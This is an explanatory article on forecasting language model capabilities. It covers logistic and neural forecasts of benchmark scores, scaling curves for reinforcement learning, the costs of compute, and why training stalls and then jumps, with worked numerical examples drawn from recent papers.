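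The scores also became easier to predict. A straight line fitted to MMLU accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before the extra training and 95% after it. The researchers used the same metric both times. Switching to the Brier score, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, had still left a sharp improvement between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs.

This result is some evidence that AI systems improve steadily on the tasks they are trained for. Scores on the same test jumped when models had met the task only incidentally, but came much closer to a smooth trend when all of them had trained on it. However, the trend is across models of different sizes that received equal amounts of task training, so it does not show that a single model improves evenly as it trains longer on the task. The threshold also moved to a smaller scale and may not have disappeared.

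The method needs a lot of suitable training data, which many tasks lack. Where the data exists, comparing models without the extra training can be badly misleading. On GSM8K, the training changed models' ranks by an average of 7.7 places, and one model's by 21.

### How forecasters estimate a task score

A common method has two stages. The forecaster trains a series of small models and fits a power law that predicts the loss from compute. A second fit then predicts the task score from the loss, usually with a logistic curve:

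**score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))**

The score starts near b, often chance level, and approaches a + b as the loss L falls. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k, which is negative, sets how steep the rise is.

Small errors in the first stage can grow in the second. For example, if the curve for a four-option test goes from 25% to 85%, with its midpoint at a loss of 2.4 and k = −10, the predicted score at that midpoint is 55%. If the loss is instead 2.45, about 2% higher than expected, the score will be under 48%. Some teams replace the average loss with a quantity closer to the task, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

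The forecaster needs results from several smaller models, and at least some must already score above chance. If they all score near chance, many curves fit the results equally well. A logistic curve cannot describe a score that rises and then falls.

The pretraining data also has to stay the same, because the curve that links loss to score may no longer apply if a developer changes the data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that models trained on the same data with equal loss have about equal abilities, even if they differ in size or design. In their own check on a few tasks, models of two different designs followed a common trend. This is compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks improve predictably, because two models with the same loss can get the same score even if the curve bends sharply at lower losses.

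While scores are still flat, fine-tuning can help predict when they will rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) takes models too weak to show an ability from a few examples in the prompt and fine-tunes them on the task. It measures how far this moves the point at which scores begin to rise, and uses the shift to predict when a larger model will show the ability without fine-tuning. The paper tests the method mainly on MMLU and GSM8K, and varies the amount of fine-tuning data to measure its effect. Like the adjustment used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the method works only for tasks with enough examples to train on.

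A newer approach forecasts scores without assuming a particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on data from 144 pretraining runs of language models, including scores on 66 tasks over the course of each run. The runs used six model sizes and 24 collections of text. NeuNeu's inputs are a task's scores from the early part of a run, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text. In the tests, it predicted scores for the last 80% of each run from the first 20%.

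NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The comparison favored the logistic curves because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. A real two-stage forecast would have to predict the loss, which would add error. NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. Its forecasts include a range meant to contain 80% of the results, and the range contained 77.6%.

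Most of NeuNeu's advantage over logistic curves came from the task's own earlier scores. A version of the network that received no information about the loss achieved about 90% of the total improvement, and the token probabilities added the rest. This fits with the evidence that average loss predicts scores on many individual tasks poorly. Because NeuNeu needs earlier scores from the same run, a developer cannot use it to decide whether to start a larger one. The developer could at least try the two-stage method for that forecast.

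NeuNeu's error did not increase on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training, and it still worked on model families absent from its training data, including models of up to 12 billion parameters. The error of the logistic curves was around four times as high on these families as on new runs of familiar models. But all the tasks were classification tasks, in which the model chooses among given answers. Hu and colleagues warn that tasks in which the model has to write an answer may behave differently. Exact-match scoring produces some of the sharpest jumps on such tasks.

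Forecast accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. The error averaged about half a point on HellaSwag and more than five on BoolQ. A forecaster can have a low average error and still fail completely on one task. If it missed 65 tasks by one point each and one task by 60 points, its mean error would be 1.9 points, slightly better than NeuNeu's. Anyone who uses such a forecast to rule out a sudden gain on a particular task needs to know the errors for that task and for earlier tasks on which scores jumped.

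## Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning on the task

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards optimizes the same score that the forecaster wants to predict. The forecaster can therefore fit a curve directly to that score instead of predicting a loss and converting it into a score.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the score during a training run with the formula

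**R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

C is the compute spent so far, and R_C is the score at that point, measured as the average success rate on held-out problems. R_0 is the score at the start and A is the ceiling, so A − R_0 is the most the run can gain. The rest of the formula gives the share of that gain made so far. C_mid is the compute at which this share reaches half, and B sets how quickly it rises around that point.

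Suppose A is 0.61, a ceiling the Khatri team found in several runs. The other values are invented: R_0 = 0.35, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain | Score | Points gained per extra 1,000 GPU-hours since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 0.40 | |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.48 | 5.2 |
| 8,000 | 80% | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 32,000 | 94% | 0.59 | 0.15 |

Each row has four times the compute of the row above, and the ratio of gain made to gain remaining also grows fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, 4:1 and 16:1. In general, multiplying compute by m multiplies this ratio by m^B. If B were 2, the score would be lower than in the table at 500 GPU-hours (0.37) and higher at 8,000 (0.59).

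In the table, where B is 1, an extra GPU-hour late in the run buys about one thirty-fifth of what it bought early on.

### How hard the published forecasts were

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and tested it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours or more.

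The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems. Scores rise fast and almost linearly in this period, and with less stable training recipes they sometimes flatten early and then recover. For the longest run, the fitted ceiling was 0.645 with or without those hours.

The team forecast that run's scores from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. It also successfully forecast scores from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours in its medium-sized runs, and from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours for Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family.

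These forecasts were easier than they sound because most of the improvement had already happened. According to the fitted values for the longest run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add about 3 points at most, whatever the starting score, and predicting no further change would have been almost as accurate. In the other two cases, the fitted curve had also covered about 90% of its rise before the forecast began. The results are good evidence that a run which has begun to level off will continue to do so smoothly, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone could predict the final level from the first third of the rise.

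The choice of formula also matters. Researchers usually fit pretraining curves with a power law, R_C = A − D / C^B, where D is a constant. When the Khatri team fitted this to data from the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas are nearly identical far above C_mid, and the power law gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to that part of the run alone.

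### Which choices raise the ceiling

Changing the training recipe can raise the model's performance ceiling or only help the model approach it faster. Changes to how the algorithm averages its updates, scales its rewards or penalises long answers mostly affected speed. The rule that turns rewards into updates and the numerical precision had larger effects on the ceiling.

The precision problem arises because one set of processors generates the model's attempts and another updates the model. The two sets calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update rule divides one probability by the other, so small mismatches distort training. Using 32-bit numbers for the model's final layer on both sets of processors raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

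That 9-point gain came from an early version of the recipe. When the researchers later removed one component at a time from the full ScaleRL recipe, all the ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of one another, even without the precision fix, though the fix still helped Scout. A forecaster should therefore not add up the gains that separate papers report for separate improvements, because several of them may solve the same problem.

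Larger changes to the setup moved the ceiling even with the full recipe:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

A training run that leads early can end up behind. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made about 79% of its possible gain and the run with longer answers only about 18%, but the longer-answer run had the higher ceiling. Model size had the biggest effect. The larger model, Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

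Some recipes broke down before they neared a ceiling. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's method did so after about 6,000. Runs with an update rule called GSPO sometimes collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier saved version worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout.

The formula cannot predict a collapse, because its curve never falls. Its forecasts apply only if training stays stable. The researchers also chose ScaleRL partly for its stability, so its results are weak evidence of how often an untested recipe will follow the curve.

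Training cuts off any answer that exceeds a length limit, and a high share of cut-off answers was a warning sign of instability. In runs with the standard batch size, training usually became unstable when 10 to 15% of answers were cut off. In ScaleRL runs on the smaller model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

### A straight line in log compute

Several groups describe the same kind of training with a simpler formula that has no ceiling:

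**R_C = a + b × log₁₀ C**

In a log-linear trend, each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant amount, b, to the score. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this pattern for both pass@1 and pass@16, but on the training data and against the number of training steps. For tasks the model had not seen in training, it reports only that accuracy improved smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear gains over thousands of steps on public tests of mathematics and programming. Its graphs for these tests average three neighbouring checkpoints (saved versions of the model), which hides small reversals. A straight line drawn after a run ends also does not show that anyone could have predicted the gains.

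Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied mathematical reasoning in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found a power law. An earlier version of the work, which Tan and colleagues released in 2025, gives the details for models of up to 14 billion parameters, tested on 500 held-out problems. If L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, then

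**log L = E − k × log C**

where E and k are constants for each model. This is a straight line for the logarithm of the error, not for the score, although the two look alike over a short range. For the 14-billion-parameter base model, k was 0.068, so ten times the compute would cut the error by about 14%, for example from 50% to 43%. For the smallest base model, k was 0.0075 and the cut would be under 2%. Larger models generally had steeper slopes, but the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had twice the slope of the 3-billion one. The 2026 version adds that the advantage of larger models begins to level off.

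Tan's formula has no ceiling short of a perfect score, so it conflicts with Khatri's if both are extended indefinitely, but both can fit within the range of most experiments. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why a straight line also fits. They derive it from the S-shaped curve by a first-order approximation, which replaces a short piece of a curve with its tangent.

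In the example with a ceiling of 0.61, the tangent at the midpoint rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute:

| GPU-hours | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.437 | 0.435 |
| 2,000 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 4,000 | 0.523 | 0.525 |
| 8,000 | 0.558 | 0.570 |
| 32,000 | 0.595 | 0.660 |
| 128,000 | 0.606 | 0.750 |

Between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the two differ by about 0.2 points, too little to detect in a noisy run. At 32,000 GPU-hours, they differ by more than 6 points. The line passes 100% at about 6 million GPU-hours, so it must stop being accurate before then.

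Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both formulas on the same runs. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on those problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off, so the line's predictions were increasingly too high.

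Two runs are too few to establish which formula is better in general, but they show that a close fit to the early scores does not identify the right one. Adding a modest amount of different training data changed which formula was better. Forecasts were also more reliable for mathematics scores than for programming and planning tests.

The slope of the line also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining started higher and improved faster, and the slope grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A forecaster therefore cannot apply one model's slope to a better model.

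Outside language models, a straight-line trend has held over a much longer range with a different measure. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that average reward was too jagged to extrapolate, but that an Elo rating could be forecast at up to 100 times the compute. An Elo rating has no upper limit, so it can keep rising where a percentage would have to flatten.

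### The cost of each further gain

Even when a trend follows a reliable straight line, further gains can become too expensive for anyone to afford. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares training compute with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers a question. A reasoning model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of thought before it answers.

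Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute. The second slope is about half the first, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times the compute (100 × 100).

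Companies could afford such increases at first because they were spending very little on reinforcement learning. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both cost 100, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. In November 2025, Ord thought leading companies were close to that point, with one or two cheap increases left.

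The figure of 10,000 times the compute is rough. Extending the straight line from 33% and 66% gives about 4,300, and Ord gets 10,000 by treating the slope as exactly half. But he also says the line is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. An S-shaped curve between 0 and 100% through the same two points gives about 11,000, so his estimate is reasonable if the ceiling is close to 100%.

A later OpenAI graph supports Ord, with AIME scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. But the graph combines results from o1 and its successor o3, which may differ in more than the amount of training. Ord also found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same scores on two other tests. This would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI has not said that it did. All his training curves come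 from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is thin evidence, with few data points and no absolute compute figures. It also points out that the slope depends on the algorithm. In Khatri's experiments, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method associated with DeepSeek. If a better algorithm doubled the slope in Ord's example, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, the same as for inference. Epoch AI acknowledges that Khatri's runs used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the improvement may not carry over.

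Epoch AI also disputes how long the extra inference cost will last, because it estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. It agrees with Ord that inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But further reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference, and for those tasks a ratio between the two costs is meaningless.

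The two kinds of compute are also hard to separate. Tan and colleagues found that larger models wrote longer answers as training went on, so a rising training curve can include gains from longer thinking. Longer answers also increase the compute used in each training step. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. Part of the shallow slope could therefore come from answer length, which developers can limit. For the same reason, a slope measured per step, as in Meta's graph, is not comparable with one measured per unit of compute.

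The chess experiments give a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning must become a poor use of compute. When Shen's 20-million-parameter model was scored on a single attempt (pass@1), the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. More pretraining was often the better choice when the score counted a success in any of 16 attempts (pass@16).

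Ord's argument is strongest as a warning that further gains will be expensive. He accepts that scores rise regularly with each tenfold increase in compute, and he gives a good reason to expect fewer such increases once reinforcement learning makes up most of the cost of training. How much more compute a given gain will require is much less certain. His most dramatic estimate, that a gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times the compute, also depends on further uncertain conversions between pretraining and inference.

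### Making and checking a forecast

A pilot run has to continue until the score starts to rise more slowly. Suppose that two runs start at 0.35, one with a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, the other with a ceiling of 0.80 and a midpoint of 4,000 (B is 1 for both). Their scores differ by less than 0.005 over the first 1,000 GPU-hours, but at 32,000 they are 0.59 and 0.75. Shen and colleagues also warn that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling from a run that stops before the score levels off.

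No fixed number of GPU-hours is enough for every task. Khatri's cutoff of 1,500 GPU-hours only excludes the early phase, and the forecast needs many measurements after that. A practical test is to fit the curve to the first half of the pilot, predict the second half, and then refit the curve without some of the earliest and latest points. If the ceiling moves by much more than it does between repeated runs, the pilot is too short. Three runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of their centre, and Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

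The held-out problems should be a random sample from the training source, with duplicates of training problems removed. There should also be enough attempts to detect small changes. For a model that solves about half of its problems, 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems give a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of at most 0.4 percentage points. One attempt at each of 30 problems gives a standard error of about 9 points, which is larger than most differences a forecaster would want to detect. Results on tests from other domains need separate forecasts.

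The full run should use the same model, data, batch size, answer limit and update rule as the pilot, because each of these can affect the ceiling. It will also repeat the training problems more often than the pilot did. In Tan's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, repeating each problem up to 25 times made almost no difference when the total number of steps stayed the same. At 100 repetitions the model overfitted, learning the training problems at the expense of new ones. A pilot with few repetitions would not reveal this overfitting.

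The evidence from language models supports extrapolating to about twice the pilot's compute, or perhaps three times if the curve is already flattening. Beyond that, the forecaster should publish both the S-shaped curve and the straight line, and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty. If the pilot's curve shows no bend, the straight line is a reasonable short-range forecast, but any estimate of the ceiling is a guess.

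Before the full run starts, the forecaster should write down the predicted scores, a margin of error and the result that would count as failure. One score outside the margin may be noise, but several in a row on the same side mean the curve is wrong, as does a fitted ceiling that keeps moving as new scores arrive. A rising share of cut-off answers suggests that the run may soon become unstable, while a training score that climbs as the held-out score stalls suggests overfitting. In either case, the forecaster should stop relying on the old fit, even if the latest score is within the margin. The forecaster cannot fit a curve if the model never solves a problem during the pilot.

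## When training stalls and then jumps

A model that solves nothing during a pilot run may be a few hundred steps away from solving almost everything, or it may never improve. The score is the same in both cases, so a forecaster has to look at where the training signal comes from to tell them apart.

### Groups of attempts that teach nothing

When every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The same is true when every attempt succeeds.

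Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often a group is silent in this way. Let q be the chance that one attempt passes, and let the group contain G independent attempts. All of them pass with probability q^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the probability of a silent group is the sum:

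**q^G + (1 − q)^G**

For G = 8 and q = 0.1, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

| Chance that one attempt passes (q) | Silent groups, 8 attempts | Silent groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% |

The formula is symmetrical, so 66% of groups are also silent when the model solves a problem 95% of the time. That does little harm, because the model has nearly mastered the problem.

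When q is low, the formula largely explains why a stall can end in a jump. As q rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and then to 0.1, the share of 8-attempt groups that carry a signal rises from 0.8% to 8% and then to 57%. Each success makes further successes more likely, which gives the model more groups to learn from. Progress therefore speeds up once it has begun, even if nothing special happens inside the model at the moment of the jump.

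An average success rate doesn't show how many groups provide a training signal. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts across 1,000 problems. If its chance of success is 10% on every problem, 57% of the groups provide a signal. If it always solves 100 of the problems and never solves the other 900, none of the groups do.

### A puzzle family that went from 0 to 100%

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, set out to train a model on problems it could not solve at all. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems that includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so it could not have been in any model's pretraining data. In the HAS puzzles, a program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of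 colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. The team had 742 HAS problems for training and 100 for testing, and before training the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. At each training step, it made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. The team tried three reward schemes:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail: 1 if the program passes every test case, otherwise 0 | No progress |
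| Partial credit: the share of test cases passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Partial credit first, then pass/fail | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Pass/fail reward alone failed because practically every group gave the model nothing to learn from. Partial credit helped because some wrong programs pass more test cases than others. But it also rewards programs that are far from a solution, such as one that rejects every robot and so passes every test case in which rejection is the right answer. Partial credit brought the model close enough to produce an occasional complete solution, and pass/fail reward then made those solutions more common.

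Little in the run suggested that a jump was coming. Sun and colleagues report that 1,000 steps take about three days on 16 high-end graphics processors, so the flat stretch lasted more than 30 hours.

The pattern also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles, and with the original model on two other kinds of problem. When the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls, the share of fully correct programs jumped to about 70% near step 200. On REGEX, a family of puzzles about matching colour patterns, the score rose, levelled off, and then collapsed when the team kept training, so a high score reached after a jump may not last.

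The method did not work on a harder family called PREPEND. The partial-credit score rose modestly and then levelled off, while the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a word other researchers had used for something slightly different. In the original cases, a network quickly memorises its training examples but only much later starts to do well on held-out ones. In the DELTA runs, the training score itself stayed flat until the jump.

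Experiments on the original kind of grokking show that the timing of the jump can vary widely between runs. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) with 40 different random seeds. Some runs succeeded thousands of epochs, or passes through the training data, earlier than others. Adding normalisation layers and other changes known to stabilise training greatly shortened the delay. When the team removed similar stabilising features from an image classifier that had learned smoothly, its runs became sensitive to the seed. The length of a plateau depends on the training method and luck as well as the task, so the 450 steps in the DELTA run could easily have been 200 or 1,000.

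### When a mix of difficulties gives a steady climb

Many reinforcement-learning runs improve smoothly, including the long mathematics runs of Khatri and colleagues. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a run improves smoothly or stalls and then jumps depends on how difficulty is distributed across the training problems.

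Their theory concerns a task in which the model starts from a known state, applies L changes in a row, and earns a reward only if the final state is correct. The model can already apply any single change. It has to learn which change in the prompt comes next. If Δ is, roughly, its reliability at one step, the chance of solving the whole problem is about Δ^L, and the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

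**Δ^L × (1 − Δ)**

The signal is weak when the model almost never solves long problems, because Δ^L is then tiny. It weakens again as the model approaches perfection, because 1 − Δ is then small.

Suppose Δ is 0.8. The model solves 33% of 5-step problems, 3.5% of 15-step problems and 0.04% of 35-step problems. With groups of eight attempts, about 4% of groups give no signal at 5 steps, 75% at 15 steps and 99.7% at 35 steps. Training on the 5-step problems raises Δ, which also helps with longer ones. If the training set includes 15-step problems, they begin to provide a signal while the 5-step problems still do, and the model improves at one length after another. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the easy problems prepare the model for harder ones even though nobody ordered them.

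If the set jumps from 5 steps to 35, the model must become much more reliable before it starts to solve the long problems. By then it makes few mistakes on the short ones, so it learns little from them and training becomes very slow. The gap is wider than these figures imply, because a longer prompt also gives the model more wrong changes to choose from, which lowers Δ.

For a simplified one-layer transformer, Huang and colleagues prove that the wait between reaching 99% success at one length and 1% at the next depends on how the lengths are spaced. The wait is far shorter when each length is a small multiple of the one before. The rise from 1% to 99% is fast whether that multiple is small or large, so even a steady climb is a series of quick rises close together.

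They tested the prediction on small networks. When trained on problems of a single length, a network learned 5-step problems almost perfectly but made hardly any progress if the problems had 15 or 45 steps. A network trained on a mix of 5, 15 and 45 steps advanced from each length to the next. With a mix of only 5 and 35 steps, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero until the end of training, even though 35 steps should be easier than 45.

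The team then trained two language models to multiply numbers. One, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers. When it trained only on 5-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. The other, with 4 billion parameters, learned to multiply 4-, 5- and 6-digit numbers when it trained on each length separately, so the number of digits at which the signal vanishes depends on the model.

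When the training mix contained closely spaced lengths, accuracy on each harder length began to improve soon after accuracy on the previous one, and even the hardest length reached some accuracy. With wide gaps, improvement on the next length took much longer to begin, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero. The comparison is cleaner for the smaller model because both of its mixes (every length from 3 to 9 digits, or only 3, 6 and 9) end at 9 digits. The larger model's wide mix went up to 18 digits and its close one only to 10, so the greater difficulty of 18 digits could explain some of the failure at that length.

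These experiments support the prediction of long plateaus better than the prediction of an eventual jump, because performance on the hardest problems in the wide mixes never jumped. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they varied only problem length. A hard mathematics problem may require a rare technique that practice on shorter problems would not teach.

### Abrupt gains that add up to a smooth curve

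Suppose a test covers ten skills equally, and each skill improves steadily from 0 to 100% over 100 training steps. If each skill starts to improve only when the previous one is complete, the total score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% over 1,000 steps, even though at any moment nine of the ten skills are not changing. If all ten skills improved at the same time, the score would jump from 0 to 100% in 100 steps.

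The shape of the curve also depends on when the model learns each skill. If it learns them at steps 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 51,200, the score rises 10 points with every doubling of training, which looks like the log-linear trend that several companies report. A forecaster could extend that line correctly without knowing which skill will come next. Someone who cares only about the tenth skill would see a score of zero until step 51,200.

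Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of pretraining. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a quantum or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th quantum follows a power law:

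**p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)**

If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that use it, then a model that has learned the first n quanta still pays extra loss on everything that depends on the rest. Adding up p_k for all k above n gives a total proportional to n^−α. The average loss is therefore

**L_n = a + c × n^−α**

where a is the loss after the model has learned every quantum and c is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size, and the loss follows a power law in size as well. With α = 1, learning ten times as many quanta would remove about 90% of the extra loss. With α = 0.083, the value the team measured for a family of language models called Pythia, it would remove only 17%.

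The theory works in an artificial case designed to satisfy it. Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. In each, the model had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some appeared much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

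For real language models, the evidence is much weaker. Loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions use many quanta, but a gradual process would produce the same curves. The apparent drops could also be noise, since the team did not have several runs with different random seeds at each size.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which the model seemed to use its parameters in similar ways. Some groups matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Under the theory, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The team measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but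 only weak evidence for it.

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of their theory by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but its model suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues also treat quanta as independent, although some skills surely depend on others.

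If the theory is right, performance will jump on the tasks that depend on a single quantum or on several quanta that the model learns at about the same time.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

When a score jumps from zero, the model may have gained a new ability, or training may have made a very rare success common. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, increasing the number of attempts per problem, k, into the hundreds.

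The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

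Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering pass@128 if it concentrates the model's attempts. For example, a base model might solve problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained version solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average pass@1 would rise from 16% to 45%, but pass@128 would fall from about 96% to 50%.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts might also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K math problems it had solved, 25 for each model. The base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. They report the same reversal at large k on programming problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely to pass every test.

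Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, long training expanded the range of letter-shape grid puzzles a model could solve, where the base model did poorly. The DELTA run is a clearer example, because pass@128 rose from 0 to 100% on one family of unfamiliar problems. This result would be impossible if training could only concentrate successes that the base model already produced at a realistic k.

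Failing all 128 attempts at each of 100 problems still does not prove that the base model's chance of success was zero. Those 12,800 failures would be unsurprising if the true average success rate were 0.01%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. Researchers can therefore test whether an ability is "new" only for a stated number of attempts.

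The silent-group calculation explains much of the disagreement. A model can learn nothing from pass/fail reward about a problem it never solves, so training with that reward alone should mostly strengthen successes that already occur, as Yue and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues got past this limit by adding partial credit, which provides information that pass/fail reward lacks. They conclude that either outcome can occur, depending on the reward, the mix of problems and their difficulty. The dispute continued in 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whose title claims that an ordered sequence of tasks can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

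Both sides accept that pass@1 usually rises on the trained task, but they disagree about how far it can rise. Yue and colleagues used the base model's pass@256 as a rough upper bound for the trained model's pass@1, and found that six training algorithms all remained well below it. This bound is a reasonable first guess for an ordinary pass/fail training run on familiar kinds of problems, but on HAS, a bound based on 128 attempts would have been 0%.

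### Finding the cause of a stall

A developer should first count the groups in which every attempt failed and, separately, those in which every attempt passed. If nearly all groups fail, the model is getting almost no training signal, and its flat score doesn't show how well it could eventually do. If nearly all pass, the training set has become too easy. If many groups contain both successes and failures but the held-out score still does not move, the model has something to learn from, which suggests a ceiling, overfitting or a fault in the training method.

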